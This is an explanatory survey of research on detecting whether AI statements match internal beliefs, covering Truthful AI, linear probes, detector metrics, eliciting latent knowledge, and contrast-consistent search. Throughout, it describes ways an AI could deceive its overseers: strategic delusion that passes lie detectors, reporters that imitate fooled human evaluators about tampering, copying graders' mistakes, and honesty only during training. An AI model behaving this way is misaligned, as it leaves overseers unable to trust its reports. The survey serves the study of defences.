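# Using interpretability to check whether AI statements match internal beliefs

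## 2021: The proposal to test AI honesty by looking inside the system

An AI system is honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only what is true. Anyone who knows the facts can check whether a system's answers are true, but testing its honesty requires finding out what it believes. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, may make this possible. Researchers have mostly tried it on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text by predicting it one small piece at a time.

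*Truthful AI*, published in October 2021 by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, gave an early and detailed version of the idea. The paper covered a broader subject: human societies limit lying through social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud, and it considered what standards should apply to machines that make sophisticated statements. One technical approach it considered was transparency, meaning tools, such as "a lie detector for AI", that let people see enough of a system's workings to tell whether its statements match its beliefs.

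### Truthful, honest and undeluded

The proposal starts from three definitions. For a system S and any claim X:

- S is truthful if, whenever S states X, X is true.
- S is honest if, whenever S states X, S believes X.
- S is undeluded if, whenever S believes X, X is true.

The second and third together imply the first. If S states only what it believes, and believes only what is true, then it states only what is true. The reverse does not hold, because a system could state only truths while believing none of them. Real systems make mistakes, so in practice "whenever" has to mean "almost whenever". The first two definitions are also weak, since a system meets both if it never speaks, or if it misleads people with carefully chosen truths that it believes.

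In the same year, the foundation Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants on "truthful and honest AI", the fourth direction in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. Evans wrote the text for that direction, which defines an honest system as one that accurately reports what it believes. Read strictly, this definition requires more than the one above, since a system that dodges a question doesn't report what it believes.

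*Truthful AI* defines an AI "lie" as a falsehood that something has actively selected for, such as a training process that rewarded it, regardless of what the AI believes. Later researchers have mostly returned to the everyday sense. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, counts a model as lying when it generates statements that it believes to be false. A lie detector that looks inside a system needs this second sense, because it has to compare the statement with a belief.

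On a functional view of belief, which sets consciousness aside, whether a machine can reasonably be said to believe something depends mainly on whether it represents how the world is and whether that representation guides what it does. A chess program, for example, computes a number for who is winning and uses it to pick its moves. If the program prints "I am losing" when that number shows it is well ahead, the message is dishonest in a fairly clear sense. Philosophers dispute whether language models contain any comparable representation.

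### The bird and the plane

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and his co-authors illustrated these distinctions with an object in the sky that could be a bird or a plane. Suppose it is a plane. The system may believe it is either one and may say it is either one, which gives four cases. A truth check compares the system's statement with what the object actually is, while a lie detector compares the statement with what the system believes.

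| | Statement is true ("plane") | Statement is false ("bird") |
|---|---|---|
| **System believes its statement** | It takes the object for a plane and says so. Neither check flags it. | It takes the object for a bird and says so. Only the truth check flags it. |
| **System does not believe its statement** | It takes the object for a bird but says "plane". Only the lie detector flags it. | It takes the object for a plane but says "bird". Both checks flag it. |

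The two checks disagree in two of the cells. In the lower left, the system tries to mislead but says something true because it is wrong about the facts. The listener ends up with a true belief and a truth check records a correct answer, but the attempt to mislead still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the system next time. In the upper right, the system believes what it says but is wrong. Punishing it for lying would make no sense, but the listener is still misinformed.

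The table omits the case where a system has no view about the object and says "plane" because an answer seemed to be expected. That statement does not meet the definition of honesty, since the system does not believe it, but it is not a lie in the everyday sense, since the system does not believe it is false. A detector built to catch statements the system believes are false could easily miss it.

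### Three forms of transparency and two hoped-for gains

*Truthful AI* discusses three forms of transparency. In the most ambitious, people understand a system's internal representations well enough to read off what it takes to be true. In another, the system explains its reasoning, which lets people check the steps as well as the conclusion. Later researchers had to test whether such explanations match the actual computation. The third is a lie detector, which requires less than a full understanding of the system because it only has to detect whether a statement differs from what the system believes.

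Evans and his co-authors hoped for two gains, one of which was robustness. Testers can put only a limited number of questions to a system before its release, and good answers to those questions don't show what it will tell the next million users. If a system gives true answers because it looks up and reports its own best estimate, there is reason to expect true answers to new questions too. A system that has learned which answers testers like could have an identical test record, but that record would be much less reassuring. Someone who could see inside might be able to tell the two systems apart.

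The other gain concerns claims that people cannot check. If a system states that a new alloy will survive forty years in seawater, checking whether that is true may take forty years, but a lie detector could establish today whether the system believes it. This helps only to the extent that the system's beliefs are accurate, so the third definition matters here too. An honest system reports what it believes, including its errors.

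### Why Evans and his co-authors did not rely on honesty checks alone

*Truthful AI* proposes the avoidance of "negligent falsehoods", a generalisation of lies that is easier to assess, as its main standard. Despite the attractions of an honesty standard, the paper includes honesty only as an extra test that a certifying body could add, for four reasons.

Some designs may be uninterpretable. If nobody can find a system's beliefs, its statements can't be checked against them, so a rule that relied on this check would be least effective for the most opaque systems. Developers who found the rule inconvenient would also have a reason to keep their systems opaque.

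A second difficulty arises if developers use the detector's verdict in training. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to score higher. If the verdict counts towards the score, training favors adjustments that let otherwise rewarded falsehoods get past the detector, even if nobody intends this.

Some systems also have no clear speaker. In a shop's assistant, for example, one model might draft the reply, a second might rewrite it in a friendlier tone, and a database might supply the price. If the price is wrong, three components contributed to a false statement and perhaps none of them believed it. The statement's truth is still easy to check, because that requires only the statement and the price list.

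The last of the four considerations is what the paper calls "strategic delusion". A system under pressure both to state a falsehood and to pass a lie detector can do both by believing the falsehood. A toy calculation shows how training could bring this about. Suppose the object is still a plane, and training awards 1 point whenever the system says "bird" and deducts 2 points whenever the lie detector fires. A system that sees a plane and says "plane" scores 0. One that sees a plane and says "bird" scores 1 − 2 = −1. One that has come to mistake planes for birds, and says "bird", scores 1. Training therefore favours the deluded system, and the detector doesn't fire because the system isn't lying. In the table above, adding the lie detector has moved the system from the lower right cell to the upper right one.

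Adding a truth check that deducts 2 points for any false statement lowers the deluded system's score to −1 and the liar's to −3, so the plain true answer scores highest. The two checks therefore complement each other, at least when somebody can find out what is in the sky. But the lie detector seemed most promising for claims that nobody can verify, and for those claims the truth check is unavailable and a deluded system passes the lie detector.

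Strategic delusion is more worrying when the false belief does little harm to the system's performance on other tasks. A model that mistakes planes for birds will do badly at any task involving air traffic, and training that rewards success at those tasks will discourage the mistake. A false belief about the merits of its developer's products, or about a politically awkward piece of history, might barely affect its performance. This argument is based on incentives rather than an experiment, so it is a reason to watch for strategic delusion but doesn't show how common it would be.

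A reader raised a political version of the same worry in *AMA on Truthful AI*, a question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The reader asked how one would decide whether politicians and chief executives inspired by the paper would decrease or increase the pressure on AI systems to believe false things, or to lie about what they believe. Whoever defines "true" for the truth check decides which beliefs training rewards. If the official answer is wrong, the truth check pushes the system toward a false belief. Once the system has absorbed that belief, an honesty check won't flag it, because the system is saying what it believes.

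The idea has since entered the general research agenda. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a synthesis of research priorities in AI safety, lists truthfulness and honesty among the areas for further work. A committee of experts drafted it and revised it with feedback from more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a conference in April 2025. Where interpretability tools can determine what a system assesses to be true, it defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses to be true. Where the tools cannot determine this, it treats honesty as "operationally undefined". This approach is close to the 2021 proposal and also depends on tools that may not work for every system. Oddly, it would class strategic delusion, in which training has pushed a system into a convenient false belief, as mere incompetence.

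### How a language model turns text into activations

A lie detector of this kind needs something to read. In a language model that something is the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "representations" for the same thing.)

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about 768 numbers as typical of a small model. The largest models use far longer vectors. At this stage, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The model also needs information about the order of the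 tokens. Older designs add it to the vectors at the start, while modern ones typically supply it inside the attention step described next, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer does two things to each token's vector. Attention brings in information from the tokens before it, so that "bank" can pick up something from "river". Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector for each token separately. Both steps add their result to what is already there, which *From Directions to Cones* (2025) sets out as a pair of equations. In words:

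vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Suppose each vector had three numbers instead of 768. A layer might receive the vector (0.2, −1.0, 0.5). Attention adds (0.3, 0.4, 0.0) and the MLP adds (0.0, 0.1, −0.2). The result, (0.5, −0.5, 0.3), is the next layer's input.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all parts of the model read from and add to. Because layers change the stream only by addition, what an early layer adds can still be there many layers later. In steering, a researcher adds a vector at one layer, and it carries forward to all the later ones in the same way.

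After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If there were only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A language model does a great deal of computation to produce a single token, so its activations can hold information that never appears in its output. That information could include something like a belief about whether a sentence is true, but whether it does is an empirical question. Because of how attention works, the vector for each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Paris is in Spain", the vector for "Paris" can't reflect the word "Spain". Researchers often take their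 readings at the last token of a statement because only a vector at the end can reflect the whole claim.

### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation vector and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest and most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

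A probe with the weights (2, −1, 1) and the constant −0.8 would give the vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.3) from above a sum of 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 1.0. The usual conversion, the logistic function, turns 1.0 into about 0.73, so the probe classifies the statement as probably true. Another statement, with the vector (−0.4, 0.6, 0.2), gives −0.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −2.0, which the function turns into about 0.12, so the probe classifies it as probably false.

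To find the weights, a researcher collects statements with known labels ("Paris is in France", true; "Paris is in Spain", false), runs each through the model, and saves the vector at a chosen layer and token. A computer then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. A cruder method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. If the averages are (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) for true statements and (−0.2, 0.4, 0.2) for false ones, the difference is (0.8, −0.8, 0.0). The third number is zero because it is the same in both averages. The more a vector points in the direction of this difference, the more it resembles the true examples.

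Such a simple tool can work only if the model stores the property in a simple form. The linear representation hypothesis, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) and many other works adopt, is that models represent concepts people can understand along directions of this kind. If truth is one of those concepts, there is a truth direction for a probe to find.

A probe that sorts its examples perfectly may still not have found what the model believes. Its weights capture whatever separates the two groups, so if most of the false statements contain the word "not", a probe that detects "not" will score well. A probe can also pick up information that is present in the activations but has no effect on what the model does, in which case the second condition for belief fails. Finally, because people supply the labels, the probe learns to track truth, or what people take for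 truth, on questions that people can answer. Using it on the forty-year alloy requires assuming that the same direction works there too.

A probe for truth also has to be adapted to detect lies. One way is to let the model make a statement and check whether the probe classifies it as false. Another is to train the probe directly on examples of lying and honest replies.

### How researchers score a detector

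Suppose a detector examines 10 lies and 90 honest replies. It flags 8 of the lies and 9 of the honest replies. Its true positive rate is the share of lies it flags, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Its false positive rate is the share of honest replies it flags, 9 out of 90, or 0.1.

Plain accuracy is a poor summary here. The detector classifies 89 of the 100 replies correctly (8 lies and 81 honest replies), but a detector that never flagged anything would get 90 right. Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. The first detector scores (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85, while the one that flags nothing scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

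Most detectors give each reply a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a reply counts as a lie. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

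A detector can have a high AUROC and still classify replies poorly if its threshold is badly placed. With the same six scores and a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one of the three honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.65 stops it from flagging any honest replies and increases balanced accuracy to 0.83. But a threshold that works well for one set of replies may not work well for another.

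A detector's flags are even less reliable when lies are rare. If only 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, the detector with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 catches 8 of them but also flags 999 honest replies, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a real lie. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate at a low level, such as 1 in 100, and report the share of lies the detector still catches.

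## 2021: Why training an AI to answer questions may not reveal what it knows

Developers who train a system to answer questions honestly, like researchers who train a probe, can only use training questions that people can answer. In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* whether such training would carry over to questions that people cannot answer. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on theoretical problems in AI alignment. They used "latent knowledge" to mean facts that a system has worked out but that its output doesn't show. The problem of extracting these facts is now usually called ELK, after the report's title.

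### The vault and the diamond

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. Its main component, the predictor, is a neural network that takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Most action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of.

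Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe. Others end with a fake on the pedestal or, in the version on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a photograph of the diamond taped over the camera lens. The predicted video looks the same either way, so the search may return either kind of sequence. Extra cameras would help until the AI found a plan that fooled those too, and Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding cameras faster than the AI could find ways to fool them.

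The predictor's computation can help here, because if a robber is going to cover the lens and leave with the diamond, the predictor must take the covered lens into account to predict the video correctly. If people could ask about the lens and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language.

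Researchers train the reporter on scenes where people are sure what happened, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They reward the reporter when its answers match people's answers, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes that nobody can judge.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues examined that hope by assuming that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

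The intended reporter, called the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, sets the human variable to match, and answers from that variable. The feared alternative is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
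|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | No | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes the diamond behind a faked image | No | "No" | "Yes" | None that anyone can trust |

Training uses only scenes like those in the first two rows, where the two reporters give the same answers and so receive the same rewards. Nobody knows which reporter this training would produce. If one scene from the third row slips into the training data and a fooled labeller marks it "yes", the rewards favour the human simulator, which matches all three labels while the direct translator matches only two.

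The argument requires some notion of what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, and considered only cases where they thought they didn't need one. In these cases, the question has to be about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The system has to be able to use the words as people do, and its ability to predict well has to depend on the information it misreports. They called this the "narrow" version of the problem. It leaves out borderline cases, such as a diamond that someone has recut, and most of the philosophical dispute about belief.

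### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

ARC's method was a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. ARC chose this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working, with little warning, on systems that are much better than people at the relevant tasks.

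One proposal was to have a skilled person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, but each person thinks of only a few. The operator exploits one that an observer doesn't check, and the observer wrongly concludes that all is well. The operator's label is correct, so training penalises a reporter that copies the observer. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter always agrees with the operator's labels. It fails only when the AI uses an attack that depends on physics no human understands, and no human operator can put that attack into the training data.

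Since better data did not solve the problem, the builder could try penalising complexity in the reporter. The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor, so the penalty might favour the translator, depending on the predictor's size. Suppose that simulating a human takes a million parameters whatever the predictor looks like. If translating from a small predictor takes ten thousand, the penalty favours the translator. But if a far larger predictor works at the level of individual atoms, and finding "the diamond" in it takes two million parameters, the same penalty favours the simulator.

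A penalty on computation time looks better because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about what is happening, while the simulator has to reason through the human model from the beginning. But the translator has this advantage only if the training questions require difficult reasoning that it can skip. Difficult questions don't help if neither reporter can work out the answer, for example because it depends on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less damaging than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever choice of training questions could overcome it.

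*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing the reporter for each step of the predictor's computation that it waits for. A reporter that translates what the predictor knows can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, while one that simulates what a person would believe seems to need the finished video. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen. The reporter can then reduce its penalty by answering "safe" at that point.

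Another idea was to compare answers across scenes. If two scenes are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the reporter is probably simulating a person. A bad reporter could pass this test by keeping its answers consistent under whatever checks people can run. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could usually do this, but they called their argument "very far from watertight".

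### Mapping the model's concepts onto human ones

Several of these counterexamples rely on the predictor using concepts that people lack. AI assistants could research these concepts and teach them to people, but finding an explanation may take far more computation than training a network to make the prediction. For example, explaining why a protein folds the way it does may take much more computation than predicting how it folds. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that needs little more computation than training the original system, since developers under competitive pressure might otherwise not use it.

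They then supposed that people could adopt the predictor's model of the world. Those people would predict the video as well as the AI does, but their new model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It would be like receiving the source code of a simulated universe and the means to run it, then having to find a particular person in the numbers. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but the researchers did not know how to recognise it in general.

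The report calls this ontology identification, an ontology being the set of things someone uses to describe the world. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, a model might represent the world as atoms while people think in solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues doubted that real mismatches would be so tidy. They worried more that parts of a network's reasoning would match no concept a person would recognise. Language models already seemed to do some of their computation this way. Christiano and colleagues warned that as these models improve, it may become harder to tell whether they are using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. They could not tell whether ontology identification made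 up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved.

### A proof that good behaviour in training is not enough

The 2021 argument was informal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restated the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a square means the agent sees the variable at the arrow's start before it decides.

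Their main example is an AI that receives a weather report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and answers a question about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to them, but no instrument records sunshine and the AI has to infer it. The developers don't observe sunshine either, so they cannot make the reward depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. In their terms, sunshine is "latent" for the developers, and ELK concerns whatever is latent for the people asking the questions.

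Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the agent represents it. Truthfulness keeps its usual meaning, but an answer counts as honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. For an answer y about a variable Y, this means

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ,

where the probabilities are the agent's own. This is weaker than saying only what one believes. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, and rain and fog 0.3 each, counts as honest when it answers "sunshine", even though it considers that answer more likely wrong than right.

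The framework makes some large simplifications. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, so there is no need to map one set of concepts onto another. The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Every question is about the value of one variable, and everyone agrees which variable it is.

The theorem concerns an evaluator that grades the agent's answers against its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator is always right under the conditions used in training but sometimes wrong under others. Suppose also that, for all the developers know, the training method could produce any agent that does perfectly in training. Then it may produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. This is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

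A variation on the weather example shows how the proof works. Suppose the evaluator sees only the thermometer. In the country where training takes place, warm days are always sunny and cold days always overcast, so his guesses about sunshine are always right. Now consider two possible goals:

1. Say what the weather most probably is.
2. Say what the evaluator will guess.

In the training country, the two goals lead to the same answer every day, so an agent that pursues the second goal gets a perfect score. In another country, warm days are usually sunny but sometimes wet and overcast. On a warm, wet day, the evaluator still guesses "sunny". An agent that also sees the rain gauge can tell that the sky is overcast, but it still answers "sunny" if it pursues the second goal. This agent has an accurate model of the weather and does perfectly in training, so a training method that does not distinguish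 between agents with perfect scores may produce it. Friedl and colleagues give a more practical example with the same structure, in which a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels and is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

The paper concludes that such training *may* produce a dishonest agent, but it gives no probability, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods have their own tendencies, such as towards simpler solutions, and one of these might reliably favour honesty. The paper's abstract omits this condition and claims that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty, which is stronger than the theorem. The proof shows that correct feedback alone can't guarantee honesty, and that developers who want a guarantee need to know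 more about which agents their training favours. Christiano and colleagues had already seen that the two reporters earn the same reward. The 2026 paper adds exact conditions and shows that the difficulty remains even when the agent and its developers share all their concepts.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. Suppose some warm, wet, overcast days do occur in the training country. The evaluator marks "sunny" as correct on those days, and an agent that notices the pattern gets more reward by agreeing with him. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that, under some technical conditions, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, *every* agent that performs perfectly there is dishonest.

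Unpredictable mistakes do less harm. If the evaluator misreads one thermometer in fifty at random, the agent can't tell which one, so the most probable answer still gets the highest average reward.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, similarly distinguish errors that a model may correct by itself from errors that it will learn to copy. They point to earlier experiments in which a strong model, trained on a weaker model's labels, avoided some of the weaker model's errors. They attribute this to the correct rule sometimes being simpler to learn than the correct rule plus the errors. But a model can learn to copy systematic errors because they, too, can follow a simple rule. If graders regularly reward agreement, for example, "agree with the user" earns a lot of reward.

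Their remedy is to tell the model how reliable the grader is with each training example, then ask for answers suited to a very reliable grader. They tested this on sums of one-digit numbers, where a model had to say whether a user's answer was correct. The model earned 1 point for catching a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the imaginary grader was. Each example included a label giving the grader's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to zero, a value the model had never seen. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, against 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% average covers nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to follow the label, and three remained about as agreeable as before.

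The result is encouraging for a method that takes few resources, but the same procedure produced different kinds of model depending on chance, which is a problem for a developer who wants a guarantee. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, and labels for the slant raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training. Neither experiment involves facts that people cannot check, so neither tests the hard version of ELK.

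### Whether reading the internals escapes the proof

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a way of behaving to each set of circumstances. Under this definition, two agents that behave alike count as the same agent, whatever happens inside them. The theorem therefore does not cover training methods that reward or penalise internal activity, and the paper lists feedback from interpretability tools as future work.

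In the weather example, the agent that copies the evaluator still represents the sunshine correctly, because it has an accurate model of the weather. It also represents the evaluator's guess, and it bases its answer on that guess. If an interpretability tool could identify both representations, it would show which one the answer came from.

Identifying a model's beliefs in its internals is hard. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "sunny" on reports from the training country. The sunshine and the evaluator's guess always agree there, so a probe that reads either one fits the labels perfectly. The probe therefore has the same ambiguity as the agent. ARC's 2021 reporter also read the model's internals, and it ran into trouble even with access to everything the predictor computed. A linear probe is a much simpler reporter. It is far too small to simulate a human itself, which rules out one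 of the failures ARC described. But if the model has already computed what a human would say, the probe can read that instead, and a language model trained on human writing is likely to compute it.

Reading a model's internals therefore avoids the theorem as stated, but researchers need a further reason to prefer a reading that tracks truth over one that tracks human opinion. One possibility is to look for a property that truth has and human opinion lacks. Contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method, relies on logical consistency and uses no labels. Researchers can also test probes on models fine-tuned to give wrong answers on cue, so that the model's answer differs from the correct one. These tests show which of the two answers a probe tracks, at least for questions whose answers people know.

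### What ARC did next

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions to ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Most entries explored ideas ARC had already considered. Christiano had put the chance of solving the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

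By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved to a different approach, mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example again to discuss how to distinguish a diamond that will actually remain there from one that will only appear to. The plan was to use scenes without tampering to find the usual reason the predicted video shows a diamond, then check whether the same reason applies to a new scene. If the new video shows a diamond for some other reason, the system raises an alarm. This avoids much of the mapping problem because nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into words. But an alarm would show only that something unusual had happened, which could be harmless.

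This requires a precise account of what it means for a computation to have a reason, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since spent much of its time working on one. ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report, according to its October 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. By 2026 anomaly detection had also become a lower priority. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of ARC, speaking for himself, describes it as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

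ARC is currently trying to estimate how a network behaves by analysing its weights instead of running it on sample inputs. Its guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. That assumption fails in the vault example, where honest answers about easy scenes are weak evidence of honest answers about hard ones. So far ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm works on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to find or use that structure.

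The same overview points out that studying a finished model may not reveal its beliefs. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone who studies the finished code cannot feasibly learn anything beyond what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, no probe could find its beliefs. The overview does not suggest that ordinary training does this, but a method that has to work in the worst case must allow for it. ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms, which the overview describes as necessary for probes that can withstand an adversary.

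Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If both hold, researchers could use an explanation of why a model's answers are accurate in training to predict when they will stop being accurate, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. He puts the chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant at about 10%. If the bet fails, he expects a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

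## 2022–2023: Finding what a model knows without labelled examples

ARC was looking for a method that would work in the worst case. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, studied the same problem experimentally in existing language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels, so the probe can't learn human labellers' mistakes. It relies instead on the logical rule that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They expected few other features (properties that a model's activations represent) to follow this rule. If so, a probe that follows it probably detects something close to the model's own view of what is true.

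### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher starts with a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and doesn't need to know the answers. Each question is turned into a contrast pair, which is two texts, one with "Yes" added and one with "No". Exactly one of the two is correct. Other answers that exclude each other also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves its activations at the last token of each, usually from the last layer.

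The two vectors differ in whether their text ends in "Yes" or "No" and in whether that text is true. A probe could easily detect the first difference instead of the second, so Burns and colleagues removed the first by normalisation, subtracting the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector. The table shows the effect on a single made-up activation for two questions, one about cats and one about spiders.

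| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Are spiders mammals? Yes (false) | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Are spiders mammals? No (true) | −4.5 | 0.5 |

The average is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's average from its numbers removes the difference due to the final word, and the sign of the result shows whether the text is true.

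A linear probe then turns each normalised vector into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Call this number p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. The probe starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty, called the loss, which has two parts:

consistency loss = [p+ − (1 − p−)]²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p+ and p−)²

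The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every text, which would be useless. The confidence loss discourages this because it is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. The confidence loss would not work alone, since it would also be zero for a probe that assigned 0 to both texts.

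Suppose the probe gives p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2 for the question about cats. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Giving 0.5 for both texts would produce a loss of 0.25, and giving 0 for both would produce a loss of 1. Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues repeated the training ten times from different random weights and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

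To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", which are p+ and 1 − p−. In the cats example, that gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A score above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

But the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". If the probe had given 0.2 to the "Yes" text and 0.9 to the "No" text, the loss would still be 0.05 and the "Yes" score would be 0.15. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers to make one decision per test set, so the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%.

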